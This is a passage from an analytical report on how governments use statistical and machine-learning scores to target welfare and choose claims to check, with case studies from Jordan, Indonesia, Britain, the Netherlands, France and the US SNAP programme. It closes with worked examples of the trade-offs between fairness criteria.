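High electricity and water use also counts against a family. Human Rights Watch objects that poor families often live in badly insulated homes and own old appliances. Nearly everyone it asked about electricity used 500 to 600 kilowatt-hours a month, compared with a median of 300. The indicator may still be useful, because richer families may use more electricity on average, but it is likely to misjudge poor families with inefficient homes and appliances.

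Cars cause a similar problem. In Burbaita, a poor village in the south, residents use old vehicles to fetch water and firewood. Mariam, whose family lost its payments in 2022, blamed the car, saying it "destroyed us". Some people had registered their cars in someone else's name, and one local activist had six or seven registered in his. The Fund replied that an older car only lowers a family's chances, and that about 25% of recipients own one.

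Some exclusion comes from the rules, not from statistical error. The Fund counts only Jordanian members when it calculates household size, and Jordanian women generally can't pass their citizenship to their husbands or children. Hiba, a Jordanian woman with a Syrian husband and three children, therefore counts as a household of one. That makes her less likely to qualify, and if she did, she would get the minimum of 40 dinars. In 2020, her family received two payments of 136 dinars in an emergency round open to families like hers. A more accurate model would not help her unless the government also changed the rule.

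Human Rights Watch based these findings on 70 interviews, 36 of them with people or families who had applied for Takaful. It did not choose the interviewees at random, and many applicants could only guess why the Fund had refused them. The interviews are good evidence of how the rules can go wrong, but they can't show how often this happens.

The Fund has a system for correcting mistakes but had few staff to run it. Between January and October 2022, it received about 100,000 appeals and had 107 employees working on Takaful, which is more than 930 appeals for each employee. In a 2020 survey by the Fund and UNICEF, 67% of applicants did not know that the programme had a helpline. The Fund says that it responded to 98% of grievances, but it did not always explain its decisions. One woman who appealed online learned only that the Fund had upheld its decision.

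#### The World Bank's defence and what has changed

In its reply, the World Bank called Takaful one of the most cost-effective ways of reducing poverty in Jordan. In a fact sheet, it reports that the number of households receiving monthly support from the National Aid Fund rose from 97,000 in 2018 to 220,000 in 2023. It also estimates there that the transfer cut the poverty rate by 1.4 percentage points in 2021 and did more to reduce poverty and inequality, per dinar spent, than any other programme in the budget.

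This is a good argument for spending money on the transfer, but it doesn't answer the complaint about exclusion, because a programme can be the best use of a government's money and still miss most of the people it is meant for.

According to the fact sheet, automation keeps human judgement out of the calculation, and applicants can see their score and the reasons for their exclusion. But Human Rights Watch met people who had received no useful explanation. Even applicants who can see their score don't know the formula's weights, which are secret. They can ask the Fund to correct a wrong fact, such as a record of a car they sold years ago, but they can't challenge how much a correct fact counts.

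Hiba Zayadin, a researcher at Human Rights Watch, argues in the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's *Poor Enough for the Algorithm?* that even a technically perfect algorithm would produce bad results, because ranking people by poverty is itself a flawed policy. She wants Jordan to support everyone at vulnerable stages of life instead. A perfect ranking would still have left many poor families without one of the 120,000 places, but it would have given those places to poorer families, so the quality of the score matters as long as the government keeps a quota.

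Jordan has since added places to Takaful, now officially called the unified cash transfer. The World Bank's *Resilient and Sustainable Social Protection Program (RSSP)* (2025) reports that the transfer reached 190,000 households by April 2025, up from about 120,000 in 2022. The National Aid Fund's *Stakeholder Engagement Plan (SEP)* (2025) describes a plan to add 30,000 households over 2024 and 2025.

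In 2024 the government approved a plan to extend the registry and its rankings to five more services, including health insurance, energy support and help for people with disabilities, according to the World Bank's *Jordan's National Aid Fund Cash Transfer Program* (2024). A new $400 million programme is meant to expand the country's social registry to 75% of the population and provide health insurance to 150,000 people through an "upgraded national welfare formula". Sharing one ranking saves families from applying separately for each service. But if the formula overestimates a family's income, that one error could deprive the family of cash, health insurance and energy support.

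The World Bank's *Environmental and Social Systems Assessment (ESSA)* (2025) acknowledges part of this risk. It warns that benefits could be distributed unequally if the government does not refine the formula accurately or apply it transparently, and that registration problems could keep vulnerable people from getting help in time. In January 2026, Ammon News' *World Bank disburses $111mln to Jordan's Social Protection Program* reported that the government expected to launch the new registry by June 2026, instead of by the end of 2025.

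### Indonesia's national ranking

Indonesia has gone further than Jordan in using one ranking for many programmes. In February 2025 the government created the National Socioeconomic Single Data (DTSEN) by merging three earlier databases and matching them to population records. A presidential instruction requires ministries to use it as their main data source for social and economic policy. The national statistics agency, BPS, ranks the families in it and divides them into deciles, with decile 1 the poorest.

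In its training slides, *Data Tunggal Sosial dan Ekonomi Nasional (DTSEN)* (2026), the agency's office in the city of Magelang (BPS Kota Magelang) describes the ranking model as a PMT developed with machine learning. The slides list 39 variables, but 18 only identify the family, its members or its location. The others include housing materials, electricity supply, assets, livestock, education, work, disability and chronic illness. The agency also adjusts the ranking with administrative records, such as electricity and vehicle data, and uses software that classifies photographs of homes.

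The slides do not name an algorithm or give an error rate. They compare the registry to a newborn baby and state that it still contains errors from matching records and ranking families. The label "machine learning" is little guide to the size of those errors, because the choice of algorithm has usually made little difference to PMTs elsewhere.

In The Jakarta Post in September 2026, an analyst at the Mandiri Institute, an Indonesian research group, described a simplified PMT built to estimate how accurate such a ranking could be. It used data on 343,000 households from a national survey in March 2025. The model explained just over half of the differences in welfare and put about one in four households in the correct decile, compared with one in ten if households were assigned at random.

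The official model may do better because it has more information, such as the photographs. But the official ranking depends on merged databases of different ages and quality, while the analyst used one recent survey.

Small changes in a family's record can move it several deciles. In the middle of the ranking, from about decile 3 to decile 7, neighbouring deciles are only 10% to 14% apart on the analyst's estimated welfare score. In one simulation, adding a motorcycle and an air conditioner to a household's record moved it from decile 2 to decile 5, where it would have lost access to some subsidies.

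#### The removal of 11 million people from subsidised health insurance

Indonesia's central government pays national health insurance premiums for people it considers poor or vulnerable. It now reserves this subsidy for deciles 1 to 5. In February 2026, after updating the list of recipients with DTSEN, it ended the subsidy for about 11 million people. Pratiwi (2026), in *Dinamika Penonaktifan Kepesertaan Penerima Bantuan Iuran BPJS Kesehatan Tahun 2026 dan Implikasinya*, puts the number at 13.5 million.

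Many found out only when they needed treatment. The Jakarta Post's *Patients lose access to lifesaving care due to JKN subsidy cuts* (2026) describes Nani, a 34-year-old woman from Bandung with thalassaemia major, an inherited blood disorder. She needs a transfusion every few weeks. A few days before one of them, the hospital told her that her cover had ended on 1 February. The local social affairs office explained that the government had reclassified her as a middle-income earner. She said her income was limited and she could not afford the treatment, and she appealed.

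Pratiwi, citing the health ministry, writes that about 120,000 of the people removed had illnesses that are very expensive to treat. A group representing dialysis patients counted 200 people with kidney failure among them. Pratiwi supports updating the data but criticises the government for removing people before it had a system to verify their circumstances, warn them and cover them during the change.

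Pratiwi also argues that the ranking relies too much on assets and takes too little account of what illness costs a family. The registry records chronic illness, but that doesn't show how much the family spends on treatment and travel. The problem could even begin in the training data. If a model learns from total household spending, including medical bills, a family that borrows to pay for treatment will look better off than it is.

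The government reversed a small share of the removals. ANTARA (2026), the national news agency, reports that the Ministry of Social Affairs automatically reinstated 106,153 people with chronic diseases. Another 44,500 people got their cover back, about 42,000 of whom returned to the subsidised scheme. Together, the two groups make up about 1.4% of the 11 million people removed.

Some of the other 98.6% may still have been eligible. Someone who is healthy may not know that their insurance has ended, and someone who knows may not manage to appeal. The ministry sent more than 30,000 social workers to check the 11 million cases, about 360 people each. The results of those visits would be much better evidence of how many removals were mistakes.

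#### How much of the gap comes from the quota

The subsidised scheme has 96.8 million places. In early 2026, the social affairs minister told parliament that more than 54 million people in deciles 1 to 5 did not have one, as ANTARA (2026) reported. More than 15 million places belonged to people in deciles 6 to 10 or people with no decile. The minister blamed the errors partly on limited checks in the field. These figures are enough to work out the rest:

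| | Millions of people |
|---|---|
| All subsidised places | 96.8 |
| Places held by people in deciles 6–10 or with no decile | 15 |
| Places held by people in deciles 1–5 | 81.8 |
| People in deciles 1–5 without a place | 54 |
| All people in deciles 1–5 | 135.8 |

The scheme's exclusion error is therefore 54 ÷ 135.8, or 40%. If the government moved all 15 million misallocated places to people in deciles 1 to 5, 39 million of the 54 million people left out would still have no place, so the quota alone accounts for 72% of the exclusions. To cover everyone in those deciles, the government would need about 40% more places as well as a perfect allocation.

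Some of the 54 million may have health insurance from another source, such as an employer or a local government, so the figure is not a count of uninsured people. The 15 million include people the agency has not ranked, some of whom may be poor.

A larger problem is that the calculation assumes the ranking is correct. If the model wrongly places a poor family in decile 7 and the government refuses to insure it, the official figures count the refusal as correct and leave the family out of the 54 million. If the family is still insured, the figures count it among the 15 million people who should not be.

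Under the recall formula, a ranking with an R² of 0.5, close to what the Mandiri Institute analyst found, puts 75% of the truly poorer half of the population in its lower half. The other 25%, about 34 million people in Indonesia, would appear in deciles 6 to 10. If subsidised places were spread evenly within each half of the ranking, the scheme would miss about 52% of the truly poorer half, compared with the official 40%. The real figure could be lower, because officials chose many of the current recipients before DTSEN existed and may have used local knowledge that is not in the model.

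#### The dispute over deciles

In August 2026, many Indonesians complained on social media about being in decile 9 or 10 of the registry although they were struggling financially. A family in a high decile can lose access to several programmes, including a university scholarship. The head of the statistics agency, Amalia Adininggar Widyasanti, replied that deciles show only relative positions, as Infobanknews (2026) reported. The finance minister, Purbaya Yudhi Sadewa, said the government was repairing DTSEN. He had given the agency about 7 trillion rupiah (roughly $400 million) that year for the registry and a census, and he expected tidier data in 2027.

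On 1 September, the regional ombudsman in Yogyakarta raised the case of a motorised-rickshaw driver whom the registry placed in decile 9. According to Ombudsman RI's *Ombudsman DIY Temui BPS, Bahas Akurasi Data dan Penentuan Desil* (2026), the statistics agency's acting regional head replied that the ranking uses about 40 variables, not just income, and that people can ask village officials or the social affairs ministry to update their data. The agency then recalculates their position.

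The agency is right that deciles are relative, but the complaint could still be valid. Decile 9 means that the model ranks the driver's family as better off than at least 80% of families in Indonesia, and that ranking can be wrong whatever the family's income is in rupiah.

Some cases like this would occur even if every record were correct. With an R² of 0.5 and the same normal distributions as before, about 4% of the truly poorer half, or more than 5 million people in Indonesia, would end up in deciles 9 and 10. But among the truly poorest fifth, the share is less than 1%. If the driver is that poor, a wrong or outdated record is worth looking for first. If his living standard is closer to the middle, the agency could correct every fact about him and still rank him far too high.

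### Britain's heating-cost cut-off

Britain has removed a cut-off from a national programme, the Warm Home Discount, which takes £150 off a household's energy bill each winter. The programme's figures show what happens when a government stops using a score and pays for more households to get the discount. Pensioners who receive a benefit called the Guarantee Credit qualify without any score. From 2022 until the winter of 2024–25, other households in England and Wales had to receive a means-tested benefit and live in a home with an estimated heating cost above a cut-off. Scotland has a separate system in which most other low-income households apply to their energy supplier.

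The estimate came from a statistical model that used a property's type, age and floor area. The government did not describe the model as machine learning. It generally estimated higher costs for older, larger and more detached homes.

The aim was to find households in fuel poverty. In England, a household is in fuel poverty if its income is below the poverty line after housing and energy costs and its home has an energy efficiency rating below band C. No dataset identifies these households directly, and many homes have no valid energy certificate, so the model was a rough substitute. It gave the same estimate to two houses of the same type, age and size, even if one had new insulation and the other had none.

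The cut-off also controlled spending. *Expanding the Warm Home Discount Scheme 2025/26* (2025), an impact assessment by the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, explains that ministers could move the cut-off to make more or fewer households eligible.

#### What the government expected from removing it

For the winter of 2025–26, the government removed the cut-off and opened the scheme to all households on a qualifying benefit. The department used an English housing survey to predict the results for Britain as a whole:

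| | With the cut-off | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Households receiving the rebate | 3.4 million | 6.1 million |
| Recipients in fuel poverty | 1.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Share of recipients in fuel poverty (precision) | about 35% | about 25% |
| Share of fuel-poor households receiving the rebate (recall) | about 30% | about 45% |
| Total yearly cost | about £600 million | about £1 billion |
| Yearly cost to an average household with gas and electricity | £22 | £37 |

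The change raises recall and lowers precision, as usually happens when a programme adds places. The 2.7 million extra rebates reach about 500,000 more fuel-poor households, or roughly one for every five rebates. The change adds about £400 million to the cost, so the scheme spends about £800 for each additional fuel-poor household that gets £150.

That calculation, which makes the change look wasteful, depends on the official definition of fuel poverty. The department also counted low-income households that would need to spend more than 10% of their income, after housing costs, to heat and power their homes adequately. About 55% of recipients were in this group with the cut-off, and the department expected the same share without it. It also expected the proportion of the group receiving the rebate to rise from about 25% to 45%. By this measure, the cut-off had saved money by excluding people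 but had not improved the scheme's targeting.

The difference arises partly because the official definition depends on the building's energy efficiency. A family in a fairly efficient flat can't officially be in fuel poverty, even if its income is too low to pay for heating.

Even without the cut-off, more than half of fuel-poor households don't get the rebate. In England, about a million fuel-poor households claim no means-tested benefit. Among households that do receive a qualifying benefit, DESNZ expects about 30% to miss out, either because the claimant's name is not on the energy bill or because officials can't match the benefit record to an energy account. The government writes to households it can't match and asks them to call a helpline, but not all do. These losses are unrelated to the heating-cost model and now account for most of the remaining exclusion.

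#### Who pays

Energy suppliers recover the cost through a levy on everyone's gas and electricity bills. Recipients pay it too, so removing the cut-off reduces the net value of the rebate from £128 to £113 for a household that was already receiving it. On the department's figures, it also adds about £15 a year to the bills of about 2 million fuel-poor households that get no rebate.

The department estimates that the change brings a net loss of £180 million if a pound counts equally for everyone, mainly because recipients use more energy and administration costs more. The estimate becomes a net gain of about £330 million if a pound counts for more when a poorer household receives it.

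#### Results from the first winter

The first results are close to the forecast. *Warm Home Discount statistics, 2025 to 2026* (2026) counts 5.52 million rebates, 71% more than the year before. This count excludes most of the Scottish scheme. Including it would bring the total to about 5.7 million. In England and Wales, the number of households that qualified through a benefit other than the Guarantee Credit doubled, from 2.27 million to 4.53 million. The cut-off had therefore been excluding about half of the households in this group that the government could otherwise have paid.

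Homes with low modelled heating costs gained most. Flats went from one of the lowest rates of receipt to one of the highest, and 25% now get the rebate. Smaller and newer homes also gained, and the largest increase by tenure was in social housing. About 96% of recipients got the money automatically, the same share as before, so the expansion did not depend on millions of people filling in forms. The statistics don't include the number of recipients in fuel poverty, so the figure of 1.6 million is still a forecast.

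#### The objection that the rebate is too small

The government plans to keep the new eligibility rules until the winter of 2030–31. *Continuing the Warm Home Discount Scheme Impact Assessment* now puts the yearly cost at £974 million. Most of the criticism concerns the size of the payment and the people still left out. Age UK's *Expanding the Warm Home Discount Scheme* welcomes the expansion but argues that £150 is no longer enough. End Fuel Poverty Coalition's *Warm Home Discount extended across GB through to winter 2030/31* objects to "simply rolling it forward at the same level, with the same rules". It calls for larger payments to households with high costs and an application route for people the main scheme misses.

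The figures support the complaint that the rebate is too small. On average, fuel-poor households in England would need to spend another £407 a year to keep their homes adequately warm. The £150 rebate covers 37% of that, or 28% after the levy. If prices rise by 3% a year, £150 in the winter of 2030–31 will be worth about £129 in 2025–26 prices.

The British Gas Energy Trust, a charity that helps people with energy debts, would have preferred a more targeted scheme. It argues that spreading the money more widely limits its effect on fuel poverty, and it worries about households with high heating costs that don't qualify for benefits. Bringing back the cut-off would not help those households, because the old scheme also required recipients to be on a benefit. The charity's first point is stronger, because the government could have kept the cut-off and used the same £1 billion to pay the original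 3.4 million recipients nearly £300 each. But about 70% of fuel-poor households would then have received nothing.

Citizens Advice, which advises people on debts and benefits, sees the expansion as a first step towards a scheme with different levels of support. Everyone on a qualifying benefit could get a basic payment, and households with higher needs could get more. The government would still need to estimate those needs, but a household whose needs it underestimated would lose only the extra amount instead of the whole rebate.

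## When a score decides whose claim is checked

When a benefit office uses a score to choose which claims to check, the main harm is to people the score wrongly flags, not to those it misses. Wrongly flagged claimants can lose money they are entitled to if the office suspends payment during the check, takes months to finish or sends its letter to an old address.

### Why most flagged claims can be correct

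Suppose an office has 10,000 claimants, and 2% of their claims contain a serious error. Its model flags 60% of the claims with a serious error and 10% of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious error | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| No serious error | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,100 | 8,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,100 people flagged, 980 (89%) have no serious error in their claims. The model is much better than chance, flagging 60% of claims with a serious error and 10% of those without one. But claims without a serious error are 49 times as common, so they make up most of those flagged.

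If 5% of those 980 people lose their payments because they do not respond, the office cuts off 49 entitled households. Nobody has found these households ineligible, as with procedural denials in American food assistance. If the office records every stopped payment as an error caught, it will count these 49 as successes too, and a model trained on those records will learn to flag similar people.

The best argument for the score is the comparison with random checks. If the office chose 1,100 claims at random, it would find only 22 serious errors and cut off about 54 entitled households. To find 120 errors, it would have to check 6,000 claims at random and would cut off 294 entitled households. So if an office has to check claims anyway, using a score this good does less harm for each error found.

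But a score also concentrates the harm on the same people. A household whose traits keep its score high may face a check every year. If it has a 5% chance of losing payment at each check, it has a 23% chance of losing payment at least once in five years. With 1,100 random checks a year, the five-year risk for any entitled household would be about 3%.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a score of this kind to choose which of about 30,000 residents on welfare to investigate. In *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, Braun, Constantaras and colleagues describe how they analysed the model for Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom. The city gave them the model and its code, and accidentally disclosed training data.

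The model combined 500 decision trees and used 315 inputs, including age, gender, languages spoken and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Each year, officials investigated the people with the highest scores, about 1,000 on average. Some only had to show documents, while others had home visits in which investigators reportedly searched through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors led to benefit cuts, large repayment demands and sometimes the loss of the whole benefit.

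The city's evaluation found the model only 50% better than random selection. When officials investigated people at random, they found an irregularity, such as an unreported change in someone's finances or living situation, in about 21% of cases. On those figures, 1,000 investigations guided by the score would find about 315 irregular cases, compared with 210 under random selection. About 685 people would be investigated needlessly, roughly 100 fewer than under random selection, but the investigations would still find only 5% of the irregular cases in the city. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the model's performance curve, called it "essentially random guessing".

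Braun and colleagues then changed one trait at a time in the training data and scored everyone again. People were 2.2 times as likely to be in the high-risk group when their Dutch was set to poor rather than good. When the researchers changed several traits together, the profile of a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be in that group as the profile of a single Dutch man. Age mattered more than any other input, yet only 52 people in the training data, or 0.4%, were under 27, compared with about 7% of welfare recipients.

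These tests show which traits raised the score, but not whether the higher scores were wrong. The city withheld the results of past investigations, so the researchers could not compare irregularity rates between groups. Even those results might have been misleading, because some earlier investigations had followed anonymous tips or focused on particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood. A group that investigators had visited more often could look riskier in the records for that reason alone.

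Lighthouse Reports (2023) and its partners traced some of the people Rotterdam's model had flagged, including Imane, a Moroccan-born mother of two who had been investigated repeatedly. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the city paused the model in 2021 after government-backed auditors found that residents could not tell whether it had flagged them and that some of its data could bias the results.

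In its defence, Rotterdam said that welfare recipients must by law report changes in their circumstances, and that finding unreported changes early keeps people from being overpaid or underpaid for long. This is a good reason to check claims, since early checks can prevent large debts, but a weaker reason to use this model, which was not much better than random selection. The city accepted the findings of bias, said it had reached similar conclusions in its own tests, and agreed that the language variables were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background.

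### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems with Smart Check, a model for screening new welfare applications. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that the model used only 15 inputs, none of which recorded gender or ethnic background. Its developers chose a type of model that lets staff see how each input affects the score. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

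The city wanted to investigate fewer applications and reject a higher share of those it investigated. In the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, it argues that the model could identify applications that needed investigation better than staff, and that it treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. According to the entry, one employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another investigated it, and a third made the final decision.

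The first version failed the city's own fairness test, which compared the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. It was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and the gap between people with non-Western and Western nationalities was larger. The developers corrected this by reweighting the training data. Among applicants labelled as worth investigating, they gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western one, and they did the reverse among the other applicants. In tests on past applications, the gap between people with Western and non-Western nationalities almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

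Amsterdam then piloted the corrected model on all new applications in mid-2023. The bias reversed, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. Investigations increased, but the chance that an investigation was justified barely changed from the old process. The city shelved the project in November 2023.

Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off was too low. More than half of the applications in the training data were labelled "investigation worthy", but staff had normally flagged only about 7% of people. Suppose that exactly half of the training cases and 7% of real applications deserve investigation, and that the two sets are otherwise alike. In the training data, a score of 0.56, just above the cut-off, corresponds to odds of 0.56 ÷ 0.44, or 1.27. Multiplying by 0.07 ÷ 0.93 adjusts the odds for the lower rate among real applications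 and gives 0.096, so an application with that score would have had about a 9% chance of deserving investigation.

A higher cut-off would have led to fewer investigations, but it would not necessarily have removed the new bias. The training label recorded whether staff thought a case was worth investigating, which the city admitted was open to interpretation, so the model could learn their prejudices along with their expertise.

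#### How staff compared with the model

Staff had biases too. Under the old process, they were more likely to wrongly investigate women than men, and apparently less likely to wrongly investigate non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. The first model was more biased against vulnerable groups than staff were, but the corrected model looked fairer than staff on past applications.

The pilot could not show whether the model or the staff screened better, because the model completely replaced the staff's first screening. The city could have compared them by having staff screen a random share of the same applications without seeing the score. Without that comparison, the main evidence from live use is that the model's flags were about as likely to be justified as the staff's had been. This doesn't support the city's claim that the model was better, nor does it show that staff were a fair alternative.

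### The French family benefits fund

France uses a checking score on a much larger scale. Its family benefits fund, CNAF, pays benefits to 13.8 million households, or about 32 million people. CNAF's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) describes the version it introduced in January 2026. The score estimates the risk that a household has been overpaid by more than €600 over six months.

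The fund, CNAF, uses a logistic regression, which adds up weighted traits and converts the total into a probability. During a transition period, it has one model with 17 variables and another with 11 for periods after France began pre-filling income declarations. Both models include income, employment, average benefit payments and the number of times a household has moved on or off RSA, the minimum-income benefit. CNAF excluded nationality, gender, address, earlier checks and people's online behaviour.

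CNAF's main defence is that the score selects only a small share of its checks. In 2024 it selected less than 1% of the 31.5 million checks CNAF carried out, many of which were automatic comparisons with other public records. But it selected 6.5%, or about 160,000, of the 2.5 million checks in which staff asked for documents or met someone in person, which are the kind most likely to burden a claimant.

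The fund's director, Nicolas Grivel, told its ethics committee that benefits depend on what people declare, so error and fraud are possible, according to minutes published by CNAF (2025). Staff make the final decision to check a claim, and a check can also show that the fund owes someone money. CNAF reports detecting €508.8 million of fraud in 2025, up from €449.2 million in 2024. These totals cover all its checks, so they don't show how much the score contributed.

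A coalition led by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net has been challenging the system since October 2024 at the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. SAF, a lawyers' union in the coalition, objects in *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026) that low income, unemployment, and receiving RSA or a disability benefit all raise a person's score. La Quadrature du Net says in *CNAF’s discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) that an internal CNAF study from 2025 recognised discriminatory effects. In a February 2026 brief, the group says the study covered both the previous model and the new one. The coalition, which had grown to 25 organisations, expected a hearing in spring 2026.

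CNAF replies that a model of this kind cannot avoid using people's economic situation. That is plausible, because people on income-related benefits have to declare more and have more payments that can go wrong. But the choice of outcome also matters, because CNAF trains the score to find overpayments above €600, which directs checks towards people who may owe money. A household that has missed out on €600 gets no extra priority, even though a check could help it.

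One input in the newer model could also discourage people from correcting mistakes. It records how often, and by how much, a claimant lowers the income figure the government pre-filled. Someone understating their income would lower the figure, but so would someone whose employer reported too much. If lowering the figure raises the score, as seems likely, an honest claimant who corrects an error is more likely to be checked.

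Pre-filling should still prevent many errors, which is better for claimants than finding them later. Random selection is another alternative, and the minutes of a later ethics committee meeting (CNAF, 2025) describe a debate about it as hard to avoid. Scoring is also spreading to other French agencies. Clubic's *France Travail veut utiliser l’IA pour profiler des millions de demandeurs d’emploi* (2026) reports that the national employment agency has tested a score for prioritising checks on 7,000 files and could extend it to more than six million people.

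### AI and the payment error rate in American food assistance

In the United States, a 2025 law gives states a strong financial reason to look for mistakes in SNAP, the food assistance programme. The federal government has always paid the full cost of SNAP benefits. From October 2027, most states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay 5%, 10% or 15% of the cost (Michigan Public, *States may soon owe millions of dollars for SNAP*, 2026). For the first year, states can use the lower of their rates for fiscal years 2025 and 2026.

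The national SNAP error rate was 10.62% in fiscal year 2025, and only nine states were below 6%, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift’s Harm to Low-Income Families*. OPB's *How a high error rate in SNAP food aid could impact Oregon* (2026) reports that the cost shift is delayed for six states and the District of Columbia because their rates were at least 13.34%.

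A small change in a state's payment error rate can cost it a lot of money. According to Brookings' *SNAP payment error rates by state, FY 2003–25* (2026), the lowest charge, 5% of benefits, applies to rates from 6% up to 8%. A state that issues $1 billion in benefits a year would therefore owe $50 million at a rate of 6.0% and nothing at 5.9%, although the two rates differ by only about $1 million in payment errors. Chance can also push a state over the 6% threshold. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026), in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program’s existence to chance*, point out that officials estimate each state's rate from a small sample of cases.

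Several states have turned to AI to find errors in SNAP payments. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that Michigan's system, MiCARA, reviews cases before approval. In three months, it carried out 17,500 reviews and identified $150,000 in potential payment errors, or less than $9 per review. Nevada spent about $1 million on SAS software that gives possible errors a risk score so that staff can check the most likely ones first. SAS reports that the software helped staff find $130,000 in monthly overpayments during its first two months. West Virginia has bought the same software, and Florida has approved $4 million for machine learning.

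Michigan says its eligibility specialists remain responsible for every decision. Nevada says its system has not led to any wrongful denials or delayed benefits. A review before approval can help a family, since correcting an income figure then may save them from having to repay money later. But Michigan has not disclosed how often MiCARA flags a correct case, so nobody outside the agency can calculate the system's false-alarm rate.

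Through its earlier unemployment system, MiDAS, the state wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud in the system's first two years. When the state reviewed 22,000 of its fraud findings, 93% did not involve fraud.

#### Why wrongful denials may not hurt a state's score

The national payment error rate for 2025 consisted of 9.28 percentage points of overpayments and 1.33 of underpayments. Both are errors in payments that states issued, so by this definition a family that a state wrongly turns away adds nothing to the rate. Michael Ryan, a personal finance commentator quoted by Blake, says that officials measure wrongful denials separately. But Bauer and Schanzenbach explain that the payment error rate alone determines a state's share of the cost.

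Suppose a caseworker thinks there is an 80% chance that a family is entitled to $300 a month and a 20% chance that it is entitled to nothing. Approving the claim adds an expected $60 a month to the state's payment errors. Denying it adds nothing, even though the family would probably lose $300 a month that it is entitled to. The state could also ask for more documents, but some eligible families would then drop out, and their losses would not count as payment errors either.

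The same incentive affects how states set up their software. Because overpayments make up seven-eighths of the measured errors, a state that wants to lower its error rate will concentrate on finding them. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities notes that most overpayments go to households that are eligible for SNAP but receive too much. Correcting the amount would fix the error, but a check that ends the benefit because of a missed letter would take food assistance from a family that qualifies for it.

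*State Incentives and Caseload Responses to SNAP Cost Sharing* (Corinth, 2026) reports that the number of households receiving SNAP fell by 9.9% between June 2025 and April 2026, while unemployment rose slightly. The same law also expanded work requirements and restricted eligibility for some refugees and asylum seekers, so we can't tell from the overall fall how many eligible families lost help because states were trying to reduce their error rates.

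## Which groups are missed more often, and what fairness would require

A score can miss poor households in one group far more often than in another, even if the groups are equally poor and the model has no information about which group a household belongs to. Suppose that 1,000 farming households and 1,000 trading households have the same spread of living standards, and that 200 in each group are poor. The model uses traits such as land, livestock and housing, which explain half of the variation in living standards among farmers but only a quarter among traders, whose income depends on unrecorded sales. The predictions are right on average in both groups.

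If the agency applies the official poverty line to predicted welfare, the recall formula gives these results:

| | Farmers | Traders |
|---|---|---|
| Poor households | 200 | 200 |
| Households selected | 117 | 46 |
| Poor and selected | 78 | 27 |
| Recall | 39% | 14% |

This happens because the predictions shrink toward the average more for traders than for farmers. The standard deviation of the predictions is 0.5 times the true one for traders and 0.71 times for farmers, so far fewer traders are predicted to fall below the line. A poor trader looks much like an average trader because the form contains little information that distinguishes them.

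A quota reduces the gap but doesn't close it. If the agency ranks all 2,000 households together for 400 places, about 240 places go to farmers and 160 to traders, and recall is 64% for farmers and 37% for traders. If it reserves 200 places for each group, recall is 57% and 44%. Either way, about 200 of the 400 poor households get a place, so the quota makes the programme more even while still reaching almost as many poor households. The remaining gap comes from missing information about traders.

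### Three criteria that can conflict

For a group g, let β be the share of households that are poor and α the share that get a place. Three common ideas of fairness are:

- **Selection in proportion to poverty:** α = β in every group. If there are fewer places than poor households, α ÷ β should be the same in every group.
- **Equal recall:** P(selected | poor, g) is the same in every group, so a poor household has the same chance of a place whichever group it belongs to.
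- **Scores that mean the same thing:** P(poor | score, g) is the same in every group. Researchers call this calibration.

The first criterion is easy to meet without finding the right people. It requires only that, within each group, the number of households wrongly included equals the number wrongly missed, so a separate lottery in each group would satisfy it.

When groups have different poverty rates, the fairness criteria conflict. Suppose 400 of 1,000 rural households and 100 of 1,000 urban households are poor, and the agency has 500 places. The model explains half of the variation within each group, and a given score means the same thing in both.

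| How the agency allocates places | Rural places | Urban places | Rural recall | Urban recall | Poor households reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone | 445 | 55 | 75% | 32% | 330 |
| In proportion to poverty | 400 | 100 | 70% | 47% | 326 |
| Equal recall | 340 | 160 | 62% | 62% | 312 |

With a single cut-off, a household at the line has a 41% chance of being poor whether it is rural or urban, but poor urban households are missed more often because most people with similar traits are not poor. To equalise recall (the share of poor households accepted), the agency has to set a stricter cut-off for rural households than for urban ones. It then turns away rural households with about a 52% chance of being poor and accepts urban ones with a 21% chance.

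The conflict is not a peculiarity of these numbers. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a general version for scores that estimate a probability, here the probability of being poor. Suppose that poor households have an average score of x in both groups, and households that are not poor have an average score of y in both groups. Calibration also requires each group's average score to equal its poverty rate:

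βx + (1 − β)y = β, so y = (1 − x) × β ÷ (1 − β)

If β differs between the groups, the same x and y can satisfy this equation for both only if x = 1 and y = 0, which means perfect prediction. If β is the same, all the conditions can hold together, but the example of the farmers and traders shows that equal poverty doesn't guarantee equal recall. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the result also applies to scores set by people, so replacing the model with a village meeting would not avoid it.

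Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived a related result for decisions made at a cut-off. In the terms used here, it is:

share of non-poor households selected = β ÷ (1 − β) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × recall

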